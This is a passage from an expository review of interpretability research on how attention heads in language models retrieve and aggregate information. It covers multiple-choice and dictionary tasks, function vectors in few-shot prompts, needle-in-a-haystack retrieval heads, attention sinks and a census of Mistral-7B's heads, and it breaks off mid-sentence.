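Bick and colleagues next tested the two heads in the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B, on a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt lists words, each followed by a number, and the model must give the number for one of them. In their later paper on distillation, they describe the same two steps for this task, with the Gather Head condensing an entry such as "scallops:50" into the newline after it and the Aggregate Head selecting the newline that matches the queried word.

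With 20 entries in the dictionary, the intact model gave the right number 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the Gather Head and to 62% without the Aggregate Head. Removing the Aggregate Head reduced accuracy more as the dictionary got longer.

Both heads clearly matter here. But guessing among 20 numbers would score about 5%, so the other heads still accounted for most of the model's accuracy after either head was removed. In the pruned model, removing either head had left accuracy no better than chance. Pruning therefore made each head seem more important than it is in the full model, probably because it had also removed backup heads.

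The result also depends on whether the prompt ends with a space. To measure accuracy, Bick and colleagues appended each possible number to the prompt and took the one with the highest probability as the model's answer. When the prompt had no final space, so that the completed text read "is84", the effects of single heads were clear in dictionaries of only 20 or 30 entries. With a final space, similar effects appeared only in much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suggest that the extra space spreads the work over more heads, which would mean that retrieval is more concentrated in the less natural format, the one without the space.

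Gathering may be unnecessary when the item to retrieve is a single token. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children. A word such as "horse" had one token for descriptions of the scene and another for speech, so the models had to learn that the two belonged together. Heads they classed as aggregate heads attended directly from the prediction position to the scene token for "horse". Zeroing these heads, but not gather heads, made the models worse at predicting the spoken word.

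### Removing more heads from the full model

To see whether the same mechanism matters beyond MMLU, Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much the dictionary score fell when they removed each one. They then zeroed the top 10, 20 and 30 in the unpruned model, which has 1,024 heads.

| Test | Intact | 10 removed | 20 removed | 30 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 38.7% |
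| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 27.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Big-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) | 45.1% | 37.7% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| SWDE (finding facts in web pages) | 90.8% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Six knowledge tests | 68.5% | 67.1% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Removing 20 heads lowered the model's MMLU score by 30 points but its scores on the knowledge tests by less than 4. This is better evidence than the pruned model's results, because the full model started well above chance on both. Removing ten heads lowered MMLU by only about 6 points, which again shows that no single head is indispensable.

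The other rows are harder to explain as a loss of retrieval alone. SWDE is the most obvious retrieval task in the table, because its answers are in the text of the page. Yet removing 20 heads lowered the SWDE score by about an eighth and the GSM8K score by about two thirds. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps that depend on earlier numbers, so small retrieval errors may accumulate. But the heads may also do something else that is necessary for mathematics.

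The same question applies to ordinary text, which LAMBADA tests by having a model predict the last word of a passage. People can guess that word only from the wider context. When Bick and colleagues removed 20 heads, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, doubled. This means that the probability the model gave the right word halved on average (using the geometric mean), so the damage was not confined to benchmarks labelled as retrieval.

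A defender of the retrieval reading can answer that LAMBADA also rewards retrieval, because the last word has often occurred earlier in the passage. That may well be right. If so, ordinary prediction uses these heads too, and the benchmarks can't be divided neatly into those that need retrieval and those that don't. A comparison with 20 randomly chosen heads would help show how much of the rise in perplexity is specific to these heads, but the results don't include one.

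It is also unclear which heads the researchers removed. Their appendix lists the 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal most reduced the score on the 20-entry dictionary task. Neither 16.22 nor 17.24 is on the list, although the 62% score from the earlier experiment would put 17.24 sixth. No head on the list is numbered above 23, but each layer of this model has heads numbered 0 to 31. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer, so the printed list may belong to that model. The damage was selective, which suggests that the mistake is in the list, not the experiment. Even so, we can't assume that the 20 heads included the pair from the pruned model.

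Asking the same questions in two formats gives a more direct comparison. ARC-Challenge, one of the six knowledge tests, is a set of difficult school science questions. In the regular version, researchers compare the probabilities of the answer texts, while in the chat version the model has to write its answer. Removing 20 heads lowered the regular score from 54.9% to 47.3% and the chat score from 84.3% to 49.3%. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same contrast, falling from 45.5% to 42.0% on the regular version and from 76.8% to 50.0% on the chat version.

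Since both versions test the same facts, a loss of stored knowledge alone can't explain the larger drop. Bick and colleagues attribute it to retrieval, because the chat version spreads the relevant material over a conversation. But unlike the other version, the chat version counts only exact matches, so some of the drop may come from models that knew the answer but wrote it in the wrong form.

### How unpruned models choose a letter

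In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the same skill without pruning, in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They put the right answer at A in one prompt and at B in another, then copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, the prediction switched from A to B at layer 24, and a single attention head caused the switch. Later layers mainly raised the chosen letter's score. Llama and Qwen gave similar results, though the switch happened at different layers.

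This agrees with Bick and colleagues that a few attention heads choose the letter, and here pruning can't explain the concentration. However, it is evidence only about selection, because Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the final token and so could not detect a head that condenses options at earlier positions.

Tests with unusual labels revealed a second stage. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to the usual labels A, B, C and D, and switched to the correct symbol only at layer 29. After further patching with numbered options, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested that layer 24 may carry the position of the correct option and layer 29 its symbol. If so, Olmo works more like Chinchilla, which seems to find the label partly by its position in the list, than like an Aggregate Head that copies the letter directly from a newline.

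Wiegreffe and colleagues also separated the skill of finding the right letter from knowledge. In their Colors task, the question contains the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", so the model only has to find the matching letter. Olmo 7B's accuracy on this task went from nearly random to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still poor at harder tests. This supports Bick and colleagues' view that multiple-choice tests require a skill separate from knowledge.

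It does not support their further claim that MMLU is difficult mainly because of retrieval. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested scored at or near 100% on Colors but far lower on MMLU. These models could match an answer to its letter, so most of their MMLU errors must have come from the difficulty of the questions. A score near 25% may mean that a model can't match answers to letters, as with Chinchilla 7B, but the difference between 60% and 90% more likely reflects knowledge and reasoning.

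### What a newline's summary contains

The Gather Head's attention pattern suggests that each newline holds a condensed copy of its option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that the newline also encodes whether the model will choose that option. They trained linear probes on the vectors at the ends of options in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict each model's choice. In the middle and later layers, probes trained on school science questions also separated right from wrong options perfectly on a colour-matching task.

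To test whether the models use this verdict, Wong and colleagues moved the right answer to a different label. They then edited one direction in the newlines' vectors so that the option at the old label again registered as right and the one at the new label as wrong. This restored 75% of the old label's lost score in Llama-3.2-3B and 38% in Qwen3-8B.

This verdict depends on the question, so a Gather Head that attends only within an option can't produce it from the tokens of "B. River gravel" alone. Other components must bring in information from the question, perhaps in earlier layers. If B's newline already encodes that B is right, the Aggregate Head's query can be much the same for every question, and most of the choice has happened before the final token. That is a weaker kind of retrieval than matching a question-specific query against the contents of each summary.

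The models do part of the selection after the newlines. Wong and colleagues could decode the winning option's position right after the last option, but could decode its letter only near the answer. Patching the record of the overall winner at the end of the options had almost no effect on the output, while the same kind of patch at the last token before the answer had a large effect.

If a prompt lists the options before the question, the model can't mark an option as correct at the newline after it, because it hasn't processed the question yet. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models with the question before and after the options, and argues that such marking can't explain their ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The post examined only the heads with the largest direct effects on the output, and it acknowledges that a circuit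 that uses these marks might work indirectly or share the same heads.

The dictionary task is a clearer case of retrieval. All 20 entries come before the word in the question, so the newlines can't mark the right entry in advance. The Aggregate Head, or whichever heads take its place, must compare the requested word with the contents of the summaries.

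## How do models combine many examples in a prompt?

In the dictionary task, the answer is somewhere in the prompt. A few-shot prompt, which shows a model several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, often doesn't contain the answer:

```
Peru → Lima
Kenya → Nairobi
Brazil → Brasília
Canada →
```

The next word should be "Ottawa". The examples show the model only what to do with "Canada". The first two lines would also support "Toronto", because Lima and Nairobi are the largest cities in their countries as well as the capitals. Only the Brazilian line rules out "Toronto". Few-shot prompts are a strong test of aggregation because the model may have to infer the task from several examples together.

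### A vector that carries a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task to the final token. To identify them, they averaged every attention head's output at that token over many prompts for the same task. They then patched these averages, one head at a time, into prompts whose answers were shuffled so that they no longer showed a consistent task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

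In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The *function vector* for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of prompts with no examples, about a third of the way through the model. GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. With a vector from its own heads, the much larger Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that each model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector preserves. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences that asked what a word means, where it made GPT-J give the opposite 46% to 68%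 of the time.

A function vector can also control which item a model retrieves. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic mostly failed for translation into French, with 6% accuracy.

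The function vector method may not work on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not induce tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples.

### Contextualising and then aggregating

Averaging over many prompts hides what each example contributes. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced these contributions within single prompts in Gemma-2 2B, an earlier Google model. Their five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

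They asked which positions in the prompt need to pass information to which others. For example, to cut the link from "Kenya" to "Nairobi", they replaced the keys and values that "Nairobi" receives from "Kenya" in every layer and head with ones from a prompt of random words. All other positions still received the real keys and values from "Kenya".

The simplest circuit they tested keeps the examples separate. Each answer receives information from its own input, and the final separator (the last arrow above) receives information from all the answers and from the new input. A second circuit adds links from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. For the capitalising task, it instead links each answer to all later ones. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, except in the first column of numbers.

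| Task | Full model, one example | Full model | Examples kept separate | Examples linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 62% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Sport | 89% | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capital city | 80% | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising | 39% | 99% | 55% | 97% |

Each task had only 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The links clearly matter for capital cities and capitalising, but make almost no difference to copying or the past tense. Their importance also depends on the model. In Gemma-2 9B, keeping the examples separate lowered accuracy on capitalising from 100% to 16%, but on capital cities only from 90% to 78%.

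Gemma-2 2B reached at least 80% accuracy on copying, sports and capital cities after a single example, so these tasks hardly require it to combine several. Capitalising and the past tense are better evidence of aggregation, because accuracy on both rose sharply with more examples.

Bakalova and colleagues then found that *contextualisation*, in which later examples receive information from earlier ones, happens mostly in the lower half of the model's layers. *Aggregation*, in which the final separator collects information from the answers, happens mostly in the middle and upper layers. Most of the function-vector heads they found with Todd and colleagues' method belong to the aggregation step.

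The researchers tested what information the links carry by replacing it with information from other prompts. The aggregation links still worked when they carried different examples of the same task, but accuracy collapsed when the examples paired countries with the wrong capitals. The final separator therefore depends on the relation between input and answer, not on the particular words. The contextualising links between answers carry more general information. In the capital cities task, replacing that information significantly hurt performance only when the earlier answers were no longer capitals.

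Neither step selects examples by their similarity to the new input. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the queries or keys in the aggregation step with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. If the model gave more weight to countries similar to Canada, accuracy should have fallen. Earlier work on text classification proposed that the model attends to the labels of the most similar examples, and classification may well use a different circuit. On these five tasks, however, the final step is aggregation under the definition used here.

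### When the examples disagree

A plain average would work badly if most of the examples were misleading. English verbs such as "put" are the same in the present and the past, so "put → put" fits both copying and the past tense. Bakalova and colleagues made seven of ten past-tense examples ambiguous in this way. The full model still scored 95%, but the circuit that kept the examples separate scored only 56%, mostly because it copied the new verb unchanged. Adding links between neighbouring examples raised accuracy to 68%. Recovering 90% required a wider set of links, including some through the separators.

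Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the ambiguous examples needed information from the clear ones that the task was the past tense. They replaced the vectors that the ambiguous examples sent to the final separator with vectors from a prompt with no clear examples, and accuracy stayed at 90%. They then replaced the vectors that the clear examples sent with vectors from a prompt in which every example was clear, and accuracy fell to 46%. So the representations of the clear examples need to include the information that ambiguous ones are present. This contextualisation seems to make the clear examples override the misleading evidence.

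Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, showed how this might work. They obtained a vector $v_i$ for each example by letting the final separator attend only to that example and the new input. The function vector of the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these vectors:

$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

On average, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector, and inserting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect. In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads attended most to the latest examples. In a prompt with ten past-tense examples, three of which were clear, contextualisation raised the clear examples' share of attention from 32% to 61%.

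Contextualisation could help by changing how much each example counts or by changing what it contributes. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the queries and keys from a run with or without contextualisation, and doing the same independently for the values. If $F(q, v)$ is the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, with 1 for contextualised and 0 for not, the average gain from the queries and keys is

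$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

This gain was usually larger than the corresponding gain from the values, and more consistently positive. Contextualisation therefore helps mainly by changing where the heads attend.

The model thus selects and aggregates examples in a single step, much as a counting induction head does. Unusually, though, the preference for clear examples on most ambiguous tasks depended on information about the examples that was carried in the final separator's query. Changing the new input mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. A head can therefore use its query to select examples even when the selection depends little on the new input.

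Adding up examples has a cost when they point in opposite directions. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied a close relative of the function vector, the *task vector*, which is the whole residual-stream vector at the last arrow. They propose that it acts like a single blended example with input $\bar{x}$ and answer $\bar{y}$. In a simplified model with linear attention, the prediction for a new input $x$ is then proportional to

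$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x}^\top x)$$

Every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. If the task is to switch the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a", the vectors for "a" and "A" would both have to lie along $\bar{y}$, which in general they don't. The equation allows such two-way tasks only if each answer's vector is equal to its input's vector or is the negative of it.

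Tests on Llama-7B fit this prediction. The task vector scored 91% on changing letters to upper case and 99% on lower case, but only 55% on switching case, where ten ordinary examples gave 100%. It did much better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), the two exceptions that the equation allows. Full few-shot prompting therefore involves more than one summary vector at the last arrow.

The equation also can't fully explain one-way tasks. Taken literally, it puts all of a task vector's predictions along one line, so the vector couldn't produce 26 different capital letters. The model's weights must account for what the equation leaves out.

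### Heads that change from one kind to the other

In a few-shot prompt where an arrow separates each input from its answer, an induction head at the last arrow attends to whatever followed the earlier arrows, so it could attend to all the earlier answers at once. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified also attend mainly to the answers, so the two kinds of head may not be different.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads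 ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can distort ablations, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

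On Olsson and colleagues' measure of how much a longer context improves prediction, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads therefore help predict ordinary text, but they add little to few-shot accuracy beyond what function-vector heads provide.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

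They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. This would explain the one-way change, but it doesn't account for function-vector heads that never scored highly on induction. They also didn't test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were missing during training. Alternatively, they suggest that the changing heads perform both functions and only appear to stop performing induction as their attention becomes more varied. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable damage, which is evidence against this explanation.

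If the first explanation is right, retrieval and aggregation may be separate jobs in a finished model, but no head is tied to either from the start. The between-head claim then describes a model at one point in training. If the alternative is right, the claim is weaker still, because a single head does both jobs in the finished model. Either way, the change may be smaller than the two names make it sound. A counting induction head already averages over many successors, and it could become a function-vector head largely by copying the relation between input and answer instead of the answer's identity. Its attention must also change, since the induction score measures where a head attends.

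A head's role can also depend on the task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer, and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that opposed the right answer on one kind of rule supported it on an antonym task.

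The models did poorly on these rules. On one set, Pythia-410M was right 54.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels. Some of the opposition may therefore come from heads that are useful on other tasks but unhelpful on an unfamiliar one.

### Does the summary hold a task or point to one?

A function vector may contain very little about the task itself. On a rival account, the model learned the task in training and uses the examples only to recognise which task it is. The function vector would then identify the task, and the information needed to perform it would be in the weights.

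Todd and colleagues' results mostly support this view. The antonym vector works for many different words, and a single vector is unlikely to hold all their opposites. Adding it to a late layer has little effect, so later layers must do much of the computation that produces the antonym. The vector is also more than a list of likely answers. A vector reconstructed from the 100 words that the antonym vector most promotes scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original.

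The sport task in Bakalova and colleagues' study also fits the rival explanation. When the aggregation links carried athletes paired with the wrong sports, Gemma-2 2B kept more than 90% of its accuracy, because it was enough to know that the inputs were athletes and the answers were sports. Wrong pairings failed in the other four tasks, but this doesn't count against the rival explanation, since a model may need correct pairs just to identify which known task it has been given.

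Tests with unfamiliar mappings separate the two views better. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran two tests on 16 classification datasets in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In the first, they gave the examples random labels from the right set, so a scathing review might be labelled "positive". A model that only needs to recognise the task should do almost as well as with correct labels. In the second, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, and changed the assignment for every prompt. The weights can't contain these mappings, so a model that only looks up a known task should do no better than guessing.

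Small models given few examples were about as accurate with random labels as with correct ones, as the rival view predicts. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both, and with 32 examples the largest models scored well above their random-label accuracy. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. So using the examples to recognise a known task can explain much of what small models do, but large models also learn new information from the examples.

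*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) argues that learning arbitrary labels may not require learning a new task. A model could use its training to judge that a review is positive, then find the symbol that accompanied positive reviews in the prompt. The second step would be retrieval, and the model would need only a short list of symbols from the context. Pan and colleagues accept that models may map new patterns back to known concepts, and say this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

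A task with a numerical rule is a slightly stronger test, because the model must extract a quantity from the examples. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B examples in which the answer was always the input plus a fixed whole number $k$. The model did well for a range of values, and they traced its few-shot ability to three heads. The summary must at least distinguish one value of $k$ from another. But it could still be a key if the model has learned a separate procedure for each value, so this task doesn't fully separate the two views.

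Different heads may carry the two kinds of information. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, measured how far each head's output pointed towards the set of possible labels, and how far it favoured the right label within that set. In Llama3-8B, few heads ranked near the top on both measures. Induction heads mostly pointed towards the label set. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of heads on that measure, but only the top 50% on the other. The heads that favoured the right label attended more to the new input, as they would need to if they match it to a mapping in the prompt.

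## Do separate heads retrieve and aggregate?

The claim that separate heads retrieve and aggregate would be easiest to defend if researchers could sort a model's heads into those two groups. They can't do this with few-shot prompts, where many heads select examples and add them up in one step. The claim is more likely to hold for long documents, because a model needs precise retrieval and little else to copy one sentence out of 50,000 tokens.

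### Heads that copy from a long text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with needle-in-a-haystack prompts. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle gave a tip for sunny days in San Francisco: eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on a position in the needle that holds the very token the model is writing. Its *retrieval score* is

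$$\text{score}_h = \frac{\text{number of needle tokens that head } h \text{ copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

A head that copies three tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.3. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They called a head a *retrieval head* if its average exceeded 0.1.

In models from four families, between 3% and 6% of heads passed, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as less than 5%. Fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. The researchers then masked the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,024 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on the needle test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. With the highest-scoring heads masked, the model still wrote fluent English but gave a wrong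 answer, recommending going to the beach.

The twenty heads matter a great deal, but the model still found the needle more than half the time without them. According to the first version of the paper, models with only the strongest heads masked tended to recover part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, they made up answers. Wu and colleagues also found that masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B hurt step-by-step reasoning, which has to refer back to the question and earlier steps, but had little effect when the model answered directly. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that ablating about 1% of the 448 heads in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, made needle retrieval collapse. The important heads were scattered across layers, and designers have since used this finding to convert the remaining heads to more efficient mixers.

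However, a high retrieval score may mostly reflect the easier task of continuing an answer that has already begun. Once the model has written "eat a", an ordinary induction head can find the same words in the needle and copy "sandwich" without using the question. Only the start of the answer requires a head to match the question to the needle.

Other tests identify different heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) scores heads by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant passage, whether or not they copy anything. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which control how much attention a model gives to relevant text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

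Under a single definition, the set of retrieval heads is fairly stable. Scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with scores in versions trained further. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, but this means little because head numbering is arbitrary in separately trained models. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that most text retrieval heads remained retrieval heads after developers trained a language model to handle images, although the heads that qualified changed with context length. The 5% share also varies with model design. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, and so a larger share.

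### Different heads for different tokens

An average over 600 tests can hide large changes within a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same copying test to each generated token separately, classifying each head as active or inactive at every step.

| Model | Average number of active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
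|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

The overlap between two steps is the number of heads active at both divided by the number active at at least one, so it would be 1 if the same heads were active at both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the active set changes substantially from one token to the next, and almost a quarter of all heads are active at some point.

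Lin and colleagues also tested whether the usual top heads could replace the active ones. At each step, they ran the model once to find the active heads, masked those heads, and ran the step again. In Llama-3.1-8B, this destroyed retrieval at nearly every text length and needle position, while masking as many top-ranked or random heads on average did so only in some cases. When they masked the active heads gradually in a second experiment, other heads became active, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads.

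Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads misses most of what happens, but their figures support a milder conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the active heads and the fixed top 20 was 0.35. An average of 13 heads were active, so the overlap could not have reached 1, and 0.35 means that about eight or nine of the 13 were on the list. When the list was extended to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.124, which they took as further evidence against a fixed pool. But the highest possible overlap between 13 heads and a list of 100 is 0.130, so nearly all the active heads were on the longer list.

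So only the pool is fixed. It contains about 100 heads, a tenth of the model's total, and a changing group of about 13 of them does the copying. This group may also change less than it seems to. A head that gives 45% of its weight to the right token and 46% to another position counts as inactive, so a tiny shift can change its status. The masking comparison is also slightly unfair, because the experimenters chose the active heads after seeing which token each one helped to copy, while the fixed list came from averages.

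The set of active heads is also predictable. The model's final vector at one token correlated strongly with which heads were active at that token (0.97) and at the next (0.93). Lin and colleagues interpret this as internal planning, but some correlation would arise without planning, since a model halfway through copying a sentence will usually keep copying it.

### Attention that does nothing

When the models Wu and colleagues studied made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. This token is an *attention sink*, a position that attracts a large share of attention even though it usually holds nothing relevant.

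Sinks make sense when a head has nothing to retrieve. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token is such a sink and scores 8, while the other 999 tokens score 0. The first token gets 75% of the weight, so the head adds only a quarter of what it would have added by averaging the other tokens. If one of those tokens is a match and scores 12 instead, it gets 98% of the weight and the head copies it. The sink therefore sets a threshold that a match has to exceed. Weight on this kind of sink neither retrieves nor usefully aggregates, even when the attention pattern looks sharp.

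*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studied a task in which a model should act only after a trigger token and do nothing otherwise. It proved that a softmax Transformer that solves this task must, at some position without a trigger, put nearly all its attention on the first token, making that token an attention sink. With ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, no sink is necessary. A head in a real model behaved similarly to the softmax Transformer, with varied attention patterns on computer code but almost all its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text.

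Removing the sink can severely worsen a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts an early finding about models that keep only the most recent tokens in memory. Prediction error rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them brought the error back down. An extra gate that lets a head output nothing removes the need for a sink, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats the success of such gates as strong support for the do-nothing explanation.

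*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are also useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens, so that small changes to a prompt have less effect. This is compatible with the view that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing to do. *Attention Sinks* (2025) argues that when a sink forms later in a text, the tokens that attend to it receive the same tag, which deeper layers still carry. If so, attention to later sinks can pass on information, although the paper accepts the older explanations for the first token.

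### A census of one model's heads

Needle tests show what heads do when a task demands retrieval. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured what they do with ordinary prose. The census covered all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks took 60% of all attention. Oskin sorted the rest by where it landed:

| Where the attention lands | Share of non-sink attention |
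|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| An earlier copy of the current token, or a token next to one | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |

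The first four rows are local and add up to just over half. The last row fits none of the operations on Oskin's list. It seems to behave like sink attention, because it adds almost nothing to predictions in the test described below. Attention to distant content words, the most obvious place to look for long-range retrieval, is less than a fifth of the non-sink total and about 7% of all attention.

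Few heads specialise in one operation. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention, and Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. Heads look more specialised if we merge the categories, but even then only 191 were almost entirely local, while 674 mixed local attention with attention to distant content and function tokens. This is direct evidence against the strict between-head claim that each head has one job.

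A small group of heads stands out in helping to predict the next word. Oskin used the attention of selected heads to build a simple rule, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. With 16 "reader heads", the rule raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points over a forecast from word counts. Always choosing the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Of the 16 heads chosen on one half of the novels, 13 were also chosen on the other half, all in layers 15 to 22.

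These heads appear to select earlier occurrences by scene or topic, not just by matching recent words, so their queries and keys must already contain a good deal of context. In one case, they completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. In about four out of five cases where the heads were right and a search for the longest matching phrase was wrong, the occurrence they selected shared no preceding token with the current text.

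Rules built from local heads added almost nothing. Oskin infers that local attention gathers information into the current position for later use, which would make it aggregation. This is plausible, but the test could not have ruled it out, because it tested for copying, and a head that builds a useful summary would also fail. The census also included no ablations, and large attention weights on small value vectors may have little effect.

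The figure for sinks may also be too high. Oskin counted as sinks the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. But Llama-3.1-8B's Gather Heads store their summaries at newlines. If Mistral-7B does something similar, Oskin excluded some retrieval of summaries along with the attention that does nothing.

### Forming the query before fetching the answer

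The division may be clearer between layers than between heads. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this by combining the request from one prompt with the text of another. Take two prompts:

> A story about Christopher, set in Valencia. What is the city of the story?

> A story about Bob, set in Paris. What is the name of the main character?

The model normally answers "Valencia" to the first and "Bob" to the second. The researchers ran it on the second prompt but replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token, in one layer, with the vector from the first prompt. There are three possible outcomes in Pythia-2.8b, depending on the layer:

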